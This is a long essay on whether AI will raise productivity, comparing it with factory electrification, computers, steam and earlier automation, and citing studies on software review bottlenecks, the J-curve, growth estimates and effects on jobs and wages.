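For a long time the evidence that rearranging factories produced the gains came from anecdotes and industry totals. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) tested the idea on individual factories, using state records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water showed no significant gain. Better-run mills may have been more likely to go fully electric,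 which would exaggerate the difference, but tracking the same mills over time also showed output per worker rising by about 10% when they electrified. Extra machinery per worker explained little of the rise, so Damron credits better layouts. He inferred this by elimination, because the records don't describe the layouts.

The mills also support David's point about old plant. After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly started with electricity, while established ones were slower to convert. Of 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 lacked electricity. Three of those 19 had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had it.

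Reorganisation explains only part of the surge of the 1920s. David and Wright give equal weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped push real hourly wages in industry 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Higher wages gave managers a reason to use labour better, which the new factories made possible. David (1989) warned that the comparison between electricity and computers would have many limitations if people took it literally.

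AI users don't have to scrap a steam engine or wait for a power line, so the factory case may be a poor guide to how long offices will take to gain from AI. It is still good evidence that a new source of power helps a workplace much less if the old layout stays in place.

### Computers and decentralised work

Computers offer a better test, since a firm can put one on an existing desk. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt matched records of the computers at about 300 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 with a survey of the firms' managers in 1995 and 1996. The managers reported how far their firm relied on teams, how much say workers had over the pace and method of their work, and how skilled and educated the workforce was.

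Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and more skilled staff. Computers were also associated with larger output gains at firms that had decentralised. One likely reason is that computers produce more information than a few managers can act on, so a firm gets more from them if it lets trained workers make decisions.

The study can't prove that reorganising caused the gains. Well-managed firms might buy computers and trust their workers but perform well for some other reason, and the survey measured organisation only once, after the period covered by the computer data. But the study weakens the idea that a technology requires reorganisation only if it needs new buildings. The firms' complementary investment, meaning the spending a technology needs before it pays off, went into training and new ways of dividing up decisions.

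### Replacing a task or redesigning the system

*Power and Prediction* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) distinguishes between two ways of using AI. A point solution improves one task or decision without changing anything around it, while a system solution also changes how people do other tasks. In factories, replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was a point solution, and laying out the factory around unit drive was a system solution.

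Point solutions spread first because one department can adopt them without asking anyone else, but they can cause trouble for other departments or businesses. Suppose a restaurant uses AI to predict demand and changes its food order every day. It wastes less food, but its supplier, who had relied on a steady weekly order, now needs spare stock or a prediction system of its own. The full gain comes only after both businesses have changed.

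A short formula shows how much an unchanged step can cost. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of a process's total time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 80% of a process 100 times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the whole process runs about 4.8 times faster. Making that part 1,000 times faster raises the overall speedup only to about 5.0, which is the limit. Halving the time spent on the other 20% instead raises it from 4.8 to about 9.3. Once AI is very fast at its part of the process, better AI adds almost nothing unless it can also help with the remaining steps, but shortening those steps adds a great deal.

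The formula assumes that the remaining steps take as long as before. If AI produces so much material that checking it takes twice as long, the 0.2 becomes 0.4 and the overall speed-up drops to about 2.5. The formula also treats the process as a single job done from start to finish. If a firm has separate writers and checkers, and the checkers are already fully busy, faster writing only lengthens the queue for checking until the firm moves staff or changes how it checks.

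### What happened when AI sped up coding

Software is the best place to look for this effect because AI is further along there than in most work, and software teams keep records of each stage. A developer writes code and saves it in small batches called commits, then submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change and merge it into the shared code. Eventually the team packages the merged code as a release for users.

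Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone on a task, produced:

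| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The bottleneck formula would fit these figures if writing had taken only about a quarter of the original time, assuming that lines of code measure the speed of writing and releases measure the speed of the whole process. This estimate is rough, because AI tends to write long code and more lines don't mean proportionally more finished work.

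Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which output at each stage depends on the material arriving from the stage before and on human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how well one input can stand in for another. At zero the two are needed in fixed proportions, and the higher the number, the more easily one replaces the other. With an elasticity of 0.25, output Y from AI-assisted material X and human effort H is:

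Y = (a·X^(−3) + (1 − a)·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where a is the weight on the material. Suppose the weights are equal and X, H and Y all start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by about 21%. Unlimited X raises it by only about 26%, because the same people still have to deal with it. The next stage then receives the smaller increase and shrinks it again.

The gains shrank further when the software reached users. More new apps appeared on Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, but across four marketplaces the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The study also leaves out software that firms write for themselves, which can be useful without being released.

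*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the bottleneck moving at a mid-sized business-software firm, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The firm put no limit on AI use, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

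Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the order went out, but each developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI and kept rising with practice. The estimate preferred by He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave much smaller and statistically weak effects, though they tend to understate a gain that builds up with use.

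The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end.

This can be read as a successful reorganisation. The firm hit a bottleneck and moved much of its checking to machines within a year, far faster than factory owners adapted to electricity. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But that measure can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain, so the firm may have left problems to fix later, in which case the doubling overstates the gain. Pull requests are also merged before software is released, and Demirer and colleagues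 found that much of the gain disappeared between merging and release.

He and colleagues found a difference similar to the one in the cotton mills. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern programming tools, so age may not explain the difference. Although replacing code requires no demolition, old code still seems able to hold a firm back, much as an old building did.

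One firm's retreat from human review might be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, and found a milder retreat. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests that did show signs of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Review fell below 30% for a group of heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, though colleagues were already reviewing only about half of that group's work in early 2024. Most organisations had not yet reduced human review as much as He and colleagues' firm had.

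Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys of managers. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. This could be because firms were adding AI to unchanged processes, or because the tools were not very useful to them yet.

### No new buildings and no old routines

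Anyone who expects AI to raise productivity faster than electricity did can point out that the main causes of the factory delay are missing. Firms rent AI by the month and reach it through existing networks. They can try a new process and drop it within a week, whereas a mill owner who chose the wrong layout had to keep it. This is a good argument against applying the factory timetable to offices. If David was right that owners waited mainly because their old plants still worked, most of the 40-year delay between the first factory motors and the boom of the 1920s had a cause that AI users don't face.

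AI needs no new buildings, but organisations still need to reorganise around it. Computers needed no new buildings either, and their benefits came with changes in who made decisions. Better software also can't speed up some of the steps around an AI system. A hospital or bank might redesign its own paperwork in a month but still have to wait for a regulator to accept the result. How long these steps take will vary much more between industries than the price of the software.

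New firms can avoid some of this by designing their work around AI from the start. The spread of electricity provides some evidence for this. Many small Japanese weaving workshops had never had steam engines, so electric motors were the first machines to power their looms. According to David and Wright, Japanese industry had switched to electricity more fully than American industry by 1930. Within the United States, North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity in 1929, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

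But new firms change an industry only as fast as they take business from old ones. Suppose every new firm is organised around AI, no old firm changes, and the old firms lose 3% of their remaining market share each year. New firms would then need about 23 years to reach half the market. If the old firms lost 10% a year, new firms would need between six and seven years. Even in North Carolina, where many new mills were opening, the share of mills using electricity took 21 years to rise from 5% to 83%.

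Start-ups also have to find customers. Judging by the app stores, this is hard when everyone else can produce software cheaply too. An established bank or insurer already has customers, records and licences, and could copy a competitor's methods once they are known to work. So how quickly existing firms reorganise probably matters more than how many new ones start, unless AI becomes able to do much of the reorganising.

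The firm that He and colleagues studied suggests that a willing software company can change one important process in under a year. Anyone who forecasts that reorganising around AI will take decades therefore has to explain why most other organisations will be many times slower. Regulation, old computer systems and reluctant managers might be the reason, but old buildings can't be. In software, forecasters can watch the gap between commits and releases. If teams are reorganising, releases should start to catch up with commits, even in years when the AI tools barely improve.

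## Does the delayed productivity gain from computers predict AI's effect on growth?

Paul David compared computers with factory motors to try to explain what economists call the Solow paradox. American firms had spent decades buying computers, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth nearly doubled in the mid-1990s, so people who think AI's gains are merely late can cite computers as a precedent.

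### A decade of faster growth

Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, gives roughly these rates for American labour productivity, which is output per hour worked:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, credited information technology with about two-thirds of that decade's speed-up in productivity growth, because firms were using much more of it and manufacturers were getting better at making it. The internet boom ended in a stock-market crash, but according to Gulf Times its productivity gains lasted around a decade, and nothing has matched them since.

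If AI follows this precedent, its boost to productivity growth will therefore be temporary. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% would leave output per hour about 14% higher than otherwise, and growth would then return to its old rate. The timing is much less certain. The speed-up came 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM PC. The same delays after ChatGPT's release would put AI's boost in 2046 or 2036.

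Computers may have raised productivity without much delay once firms owned enough of them. In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Oliner and Sichel calculated that computers made up only about 2% of business equipment and buildings, too small a share to affect national figures much, however useful each machine was. If they were right, how much firms use AI is a better guide to its effect on growth than how many years have passed.

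### Steam was slower still

Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to growth in British labour productivity. He used growth accounting, which weights the growth of each input by its share of national income. If steam engines earn 1% of national income and steam power per worker grows by 10% a year, they add 0.1 percentage points to growth. Crafts then added the gains from better engines.

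| Period | Steam's contribution per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam power added almost nothing measurable to productivity growth for sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned a great deal of coal, and water wheels were often cheaper. Steam's peak contribution of 0.41 percentage points looks small today, but it was perhaps a third of British productivity growth, which was little more than 1% a year at the time.

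In an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002), Crafts found that before the mid-1990s computers had already contributed far more to growth than steam had at a similar stage, and at least as much as electricity had. To him, the puzzle was why people had expected so much so soon.

Growth accounting probably understates steam's contribution. It counts the costs that steam engines saved but has no good way to count industries that would never have existed without railways. The same problem affects AI. A technology can contribute little to measured growth and still greatly change how people live, so Crafts's figures are useful for national statistics but a poor guide to how much society will change.

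### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, suggest why productivity statistics might mislead in a predictable way. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends time training staff, redesigning work and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the hours but mostly leave out the assets those hours create. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms build these assets and rises when they use them, in a J shape.

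A simple identity captures both effects:

Q/L = (A·F(K, L, N) − U) / L

Here Q is measured output, L is hours worked and K is ordinary capital. N is the stock of unmeasured assets, and U is the value of the work done each year to add to it. F converts the inputs into total output, and A is the efficiency of that conversion. A higher U lowers measured productivity now but raises it later by increasing N.

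In a hypothetical firm, staff work 100 hours and produce 10 units an hour. In year 1 they spend a tenth of their time reorganising around AI. In year 2 they go back to normal work, and the new methods raise output by 12%.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total output, including unmeasured investment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Unmeasured investment | 0 | 100 | 0 |
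| Measured output | 1,000 | 900 | 1,120 |
| Measured output per hour | 10 | 9 | 11.2 |

Official figures would show a 10% fall and then a 24% rise, even though the firm's efficiency, A, never changed. The firm gave up 100 units and got back 120, which is a good but unremarkable return.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure this for computers. Nobody records U directly, so they inferred it from share prices. If investors value a firm's software at more than it cost, the excess may reflect the trained staff and new routines that came with it. They concluded that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. But high share prices can also reflect monopoly profits or a bubble, and both are serious possibilities for AI firms.

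The J-curve also requires a lot of unmeasured investment to hide a large productivity gain. Hiding a real gain of one percentage point a year for three years would require unmeasured investment to grow by about 3% of output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts nonfarm businesses at about 76% of US GDP, so that comes to around $700 billion a year. By comparison, the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, according to the New York Fed blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). Spending on data centres isn't part of the unmeasured investment, because statisticians already count it.

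Three percent of output is equivalent to a little over an hour a week of every worker's time, which isn't absurd for a country learning a new tool. But Americans used generative AI in only 6.3% of their work hours in mid-2026, so they would have to spend about one hour learning and reorganising for every two hours they used it. A J-curve could therefore be hiding some of AI's productivity gains, but a hidden boom is unlikely.

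### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect using a result from the economist Charles Hulten rather than a historical precedent. Hulten showed that, for small changes, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with tasks making up 19.9% of the economy. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6%. Early experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so the full saving is about 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. Multiplying the two results gives:

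0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year estimate to about 0.53% because he expected the remaining tasks to be harder for AI than those in the experiments.

The multiplication is easy to follow, but its inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early chatbots. If firms used AI for all the exposed tasks at the same saving, the gain would be 2.9% over the decade. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same framework and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. When they instead assumed that AI would repeat the electricity or computer boom, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points.

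Anthropic's estimate was higher still. BMO Economics reports that in November 2025 the company expected current models to add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, then cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Most private-sector economists expected 0.1 to 0.3. BMO Economics points out that Anthropic sells AI, but the large revision within a few months is a better reason for caution.

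Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could be the largest benefits. A less common objection is that it may overestimate the gains from the tasks it does cover, because a saving on one task may shrink before it reaches a customer, as happened with code and releases.

### Two per cent a year

The broadest historical argument for modest effects is that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electric light, the car, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet did not change that long-run rate. Charles Jones makes this argument in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published the paper, summarises it on his blog, Conversable Economist. Today's desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but people's productivity has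 not risen in proportion.

Jones's explanation is that weak links limit growth across the economy, much as bottlenecks limit productivity in coding. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and making it free would help but wouldn't transform everything else. In one illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

That figure is very sensitive to how easily people can substitute one input for another. Suppose AI makes a share s of inputs unlimited, and the elasticity of substitution between inputs is σ, with σ below 1. Output is then multiplied by:

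(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.2 raises output by 19%, the same gain as in Jones's illustration, and an elasticity of 0.5 doubles it. Even a 19% gain, spread over twenty years, would add nearly 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, not far short of what the computer boom added.

The steady trend has other problems as a forecasting tool. It begins in 1870, after growth had already sped up from the much lower rates of earlier centuries, so a longer series would include the kind of break that the trend seems to rule out. The trend also doesn't show that each technology had no effect. Taylor suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%, in which case AI could matter enormously without changing the trend. Some growth models predict a break because AI could do research itself, while earlier inventions only assisted researchers.

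The average also obscures too much variation in growth for a ten-year forecast. Productivity growth of 2.8% a year raises output per hour by 32% in a decade, while growth of 1.3% raises it by 14%. Both rates have occurred since 1995, though the long-run trend barely changed.

### The 2026 figures

American productivity growth has picked up. Nonfarm output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Mutikani reported in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, above the 2.8% economists had forecast. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This improvement only brings growth back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.1%.

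Quarterly figures are too erratic to be evidence about AI. The November release also revised second-quarter growth up from 1.4% to 2.1%. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised measured productivity. Together with a good fourth quarter, this lifted average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That increase is as large as the whole annual effect that most private-sector economists expect from AI.

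Timing is the main argument against crediting AI with the pickup in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Productivity growth in the business sector, which includes farms, slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025 while AI use was spreading, which fits their conclusion. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

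The argument that AI caused the productivity gains is based on where they occurred. A Goldman Sachs analysis covered in Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* found them concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting, where AI is most useful, and in the fastest-growing large companies. Goldman thought it premature to credit AI with all of the acceleration. These industries had also invested heavily in cloud computing and data before chatbots arrived, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from those earlier investments.

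Other economists fall between these positions or reject the AI explanation. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity was by then about 4% above the level implied by its old 1.5% growth trend, so on Furman's estimate AI explains roughly an eighth of the improvement. He expects growth of around 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley predict. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai in July, before the stronger autumn figures, that total factor productivity had not driven growth in 2024 and 2025 and had turned negative in 2026.

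AI's share of work hours rose by about 2.2 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2026. If people got a third more done in those extra hours, the increase would have added about 0.7% to output in under two years. That is a significant gain, but it can't account for the whole pickup, which had started earlier. This rough estimate also assumes that firms turned the time saved into output.

In a survey of economists by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), 70% expected AI to boost productivity modestly to moderately over three years, and only 4% expected a transformative boost. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of the St. Louis Fed says the data are inconclusive on whether faster growth will last.

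### Why a dip can't yet be told from a disappointment

A fall in measured productivity doesn't show whether a firm's AI investment is useful. The firm in the J-curve example had measured productivity of 9 in year 1, and a firm that spent the same tenth of its time on a useless AI project would also have 9. The two differ only in N, the unmeasured stock, which is worth 100 in the first firm and nothing in the second. Flat productivity is also ambiguous. It stays at 10 in a firm that ignores AI, and also in one whose total output rises to 1,100 while it puts 100 of that into reorganising.

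Furman sees all of these among American firms. Some are hiring people to explore AI and producing less per hour, most have hardly begun, and perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well. He assumes the struggling firms will succeed in time. He may be right, but firms in a temporary dip and firms making a mistake would both appear to be struggling today.

Monsanto reports in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* that the St. Louis Fed found about 95% of executives' remarks on AI and productivity concerned future gains, compared with 74% of their other remarks on productivity. This doesn't settle the question either, because managers would talk this way whether they were in the early dip of a J-curve or had overpaid for AI.

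Even the rising part of the curve can be hard to recognise. Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* points out that the productivity boom was already well under way when he made this prediction.

Forecasters can test the J-curve by specifying a group of firms and a date by which their gains should appear. If it is correct, firms that finished reorganising in 2025 should become more productive than similar firms that didn't, and the gap should appear before any national boom. If those firms still show no advantage by 2028 or so, hidden investment will be a weak explanation for the missing gains.

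### What investment booms leave behind

Railways and telecommunications give reason to doubt that the sums going into AI are evidence of coming gains, as some people believe, or of a bubble, as others do. American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines, and many went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how this brought down one of New York's biggest banks and set off the panic of 1873. In the late 1990s telecommunications firms laid far more optical cable than anyone needed, and several of the largest failed soon afterwards. Yet trains kept running, and cheap network capacity later carried online video and cloud computing.

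Investors can lose money on a technology shortly before it contributes most to economic growth. British railway shares collapsed after 1845, but Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution to growth peak between 1850 and 1870, mostly because of railways.

Carlota Perez built a general account from such cases in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first half, which she calls installation, investment in new infrastructure grows into a frenzy that ends in a crash. In the second half, deployment, governments and firms reform their institutions and the technology's benefits spread widely.

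On this account, a collapse in AI shares wouldn't show that AI had failed. But Perez's scheme can't be used to predict when a crash will come or whether one is inevitable, because it rests on only five cases and historians identify the turning points afterwards. It is also unclear where AI fits in the scheme. If AI began a new revolution in 2022, the present spending looks like an early frenzy. But Perez argued in a 2024 essay that AI is part of the computer revolution that began in 1971. In that case, the frenzy was the dot-com boom, and today's spending has no obvious place in the cycle.

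A good outcome after a crash isn't guaranteed either. EconoFact suggests that a better kind of AI could replace today's language models, much as railways largely replaced canals. It also describes a milder possibility in which AI makes the firms that use it more productive, but competition keeps AI developers' profits low. In that case, the developers' share prices would be a poor guide to how much AI benefits everyone else.

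The order of events also differs from the 1990s. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), the productivity boom was already well established in the data when companies made their largest investments at the end of that decade. AI firms are investing before any clear productivity gain has appeared. Unlike the railways, they could at first pay for much of this out of profits, but 冯's article reports that Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative by July 2026. If AI developers come to depend on borrowing, disappointing returns would more easily cause losses for lenders.

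AI infrastructure also wears out sooner than railway tracks and buried cables, which were still useful decades after their first owners went bankrupt. Firms typically write off AI chips over about five or six years, although the buildings and power connections will last longer. If most businesses need ten years to reorganise, the chips that investors are paying for now will be scrap before those businesses are ready to use them.

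## What do earlier waves of automation suggest about jobs and wages?

If businesses take ten years to reorganise around AI, their workers also have ten years to retrain or move. Optimists about jobs usually add that earlier machines created about as much work as they destroyed, which is roughly right over two centuries. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that repeated waves of technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. But wages have sometimes stalled for decades, and some groups of workers never recovered.

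### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains both outcomes by treating production as a set of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can do. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. When capital takes over a task, workers' share of income falls (the displacement effect). When an economy gains new tasks that people do better than machines, workers' share rises (the reinstatement effect). Both changes also make production cheaper, so output grows and firms want more of the remaining human work (the productivity effect).

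In the simplest version of the model, all tasks lie between N − 1 and N. Capital does those up to I and people do the rest, so:

wage bill = output × (N − I)

The wage bill is the total employers pay for labour. Automation raises I. New tasks raise N, and each one replaces an old task at the bottom of the range.

Suppose people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and output is 100, so the wage bill is 60. Machines then take over six of those tasks, and labour's share of output falls to 54%. If the machines are good enough to raise output by 20%, the wage bill rises to about 65. If they are barely cheaper than the people they replaced and raise output by only 3%, it falls to about 56. Output has to grow by about 11% for workers as a group to earn as much as before. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated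 customer service that replaces staff without doing the job well.

The mechanisation of American farming shows how these effects combine. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because production shifted towards industry, which used more labour, and because new factory jobs raised labour's share of industrial income from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

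For the period since the Second World War, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect added to or subtracted from the American wage bill per person:

| Change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Wage bill per person, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

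For forty years, new tasks created almost exactly as much demand for labour as automation removed. Then automation began displacing labour faster while new tasks added less demand, and by 2017 the imbalance had reduced labour demand by about 10%. A forecaster can therefore use one country's recent history to argue either that new tasks will offset automation or that they won't.

Acemoglu and Restrepo made these estimates indirectly, without a count of tasks. They looked for changes in labour's share of an industry's income that wages and capital costs could not explain, and attributed the unexplained falls to automation and the unexplained rises to new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so a rise in monopoly profits would wrongly count as displacement by automation.

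### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) looked for new work more directly by comparing eight decades of Census Bureau job title lists. They estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, the share was 74% among professionals.

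This is good evidence that reinstatement has been large, but it happened over 78 years. At a constant rate, about 1.2% of employment would have moved into new titles each year. Someone who lost a job in 1985 could not wait for a title that appeared in 2005. The 60% figure also doesn't measure whether displaced workers got the new jobs or what those jobs paid.

Estimates of new work depend on which lists of job titles economists use. In data from Autor and colleagues, titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of work in 2000. Jeffrey Lin started from a different list and put new work at 4.4% in the same year. Some new titles are also only new names for old work.

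The figure's bigger weakness as a forecast is that it measures how often people ended up doing new work when no machine could learn most of it. New tasks could appear just as fast in future, but software could do many of them.

### British wages after 1780

In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for prices). The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

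| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so wages nearly caught up. But someone who started work in 1780 would have died before wages began to rise quickly.

Historians dispute the first row. Allen relied on wage estimates by Charles Feinstein, who concluded in 1998 that the living standard of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much of the disagreement is about prices, because the result depends on how much historians assume families spent on bread, rent and cotton clothing. Gregory Clark's 2005 price index again made wage growth look faster, and Allen defended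 the lower estimates in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007).

The cause of the pause matters even more for a forecast about AI. Kishtainy interprets it as a period when displacement outweighed reinstatement, which AI could repeat. Allen himself argued that new machinery raised demand for scarce capital, so profits took a growing share of income until owners had reinvested enough for wages to rise. Britain was also at war with France for much of the period, its population was growing fast, and until 1846 tariffs on imported grain kept bread expensive. If those conditions held wages down, the pause is much weaker evidence about the effects of automation.

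The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheap, which increased demand for cloth and so raised hand-loom weavers' wages. The power loom later mechanised weaving, and Engels found the remaining hand-loom weavers working up to 18 hours a day for collapsing pay. A weaver whose wages rose in the earlier period could have wrongly concluded that later machines would help weavers too.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

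The best-known optimistic case comes from the economist James Bessen's *Learning by Doing* (2015). American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and their number rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Yet the number of bank tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. This implies a fall of only about 7% in the total number of urban tellers (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), because the extra branches made up for most of the cut. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

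Teller jobs grew only modestly compared with total American employment, which rose by about 40% between 1980 and 2010. Deregulation also supported teller jobs, because states and then Congress lifted restrictions on where banks could open branches. Without that change, banks might have kept the savings from automation and employed fewer tellers.

Teller employment has since fallen sharply, to roughly 350,000 by 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a further fall of about 15% over the following decade. Customers could now pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones, so they had less reason to visit a branch, and banks closed branches. The cash machine had taken over one of a teller's tasks but had not removed the need for branches.

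Bessen was right about cash machines, but his account couldn't show that tellers were safe from the next technology. The weavers had a similar history, though it ended much worse for them. Similarly, if today's AI tools help an occupation, that is weak evidence about its prospects once the tools can do more of the job.

### A sudden gain and a slow one

The speed of change might determine how painful the adjustment is. Esposito and Zhang model this in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, where established firms need less labour as AI makes them more efficient, while new products create work.

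Between 1982 and 1998, during the computer era, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million on balance. A new firm can only add jobs, since it had none before, so these totals don't show that computers created the work. Comparing industries gives a better test. By 1982, industries more exposed to automation had lost noticeably more jobs at older firms. New firms in those industries seemed to make up some of the difference by 1998, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no recovery.

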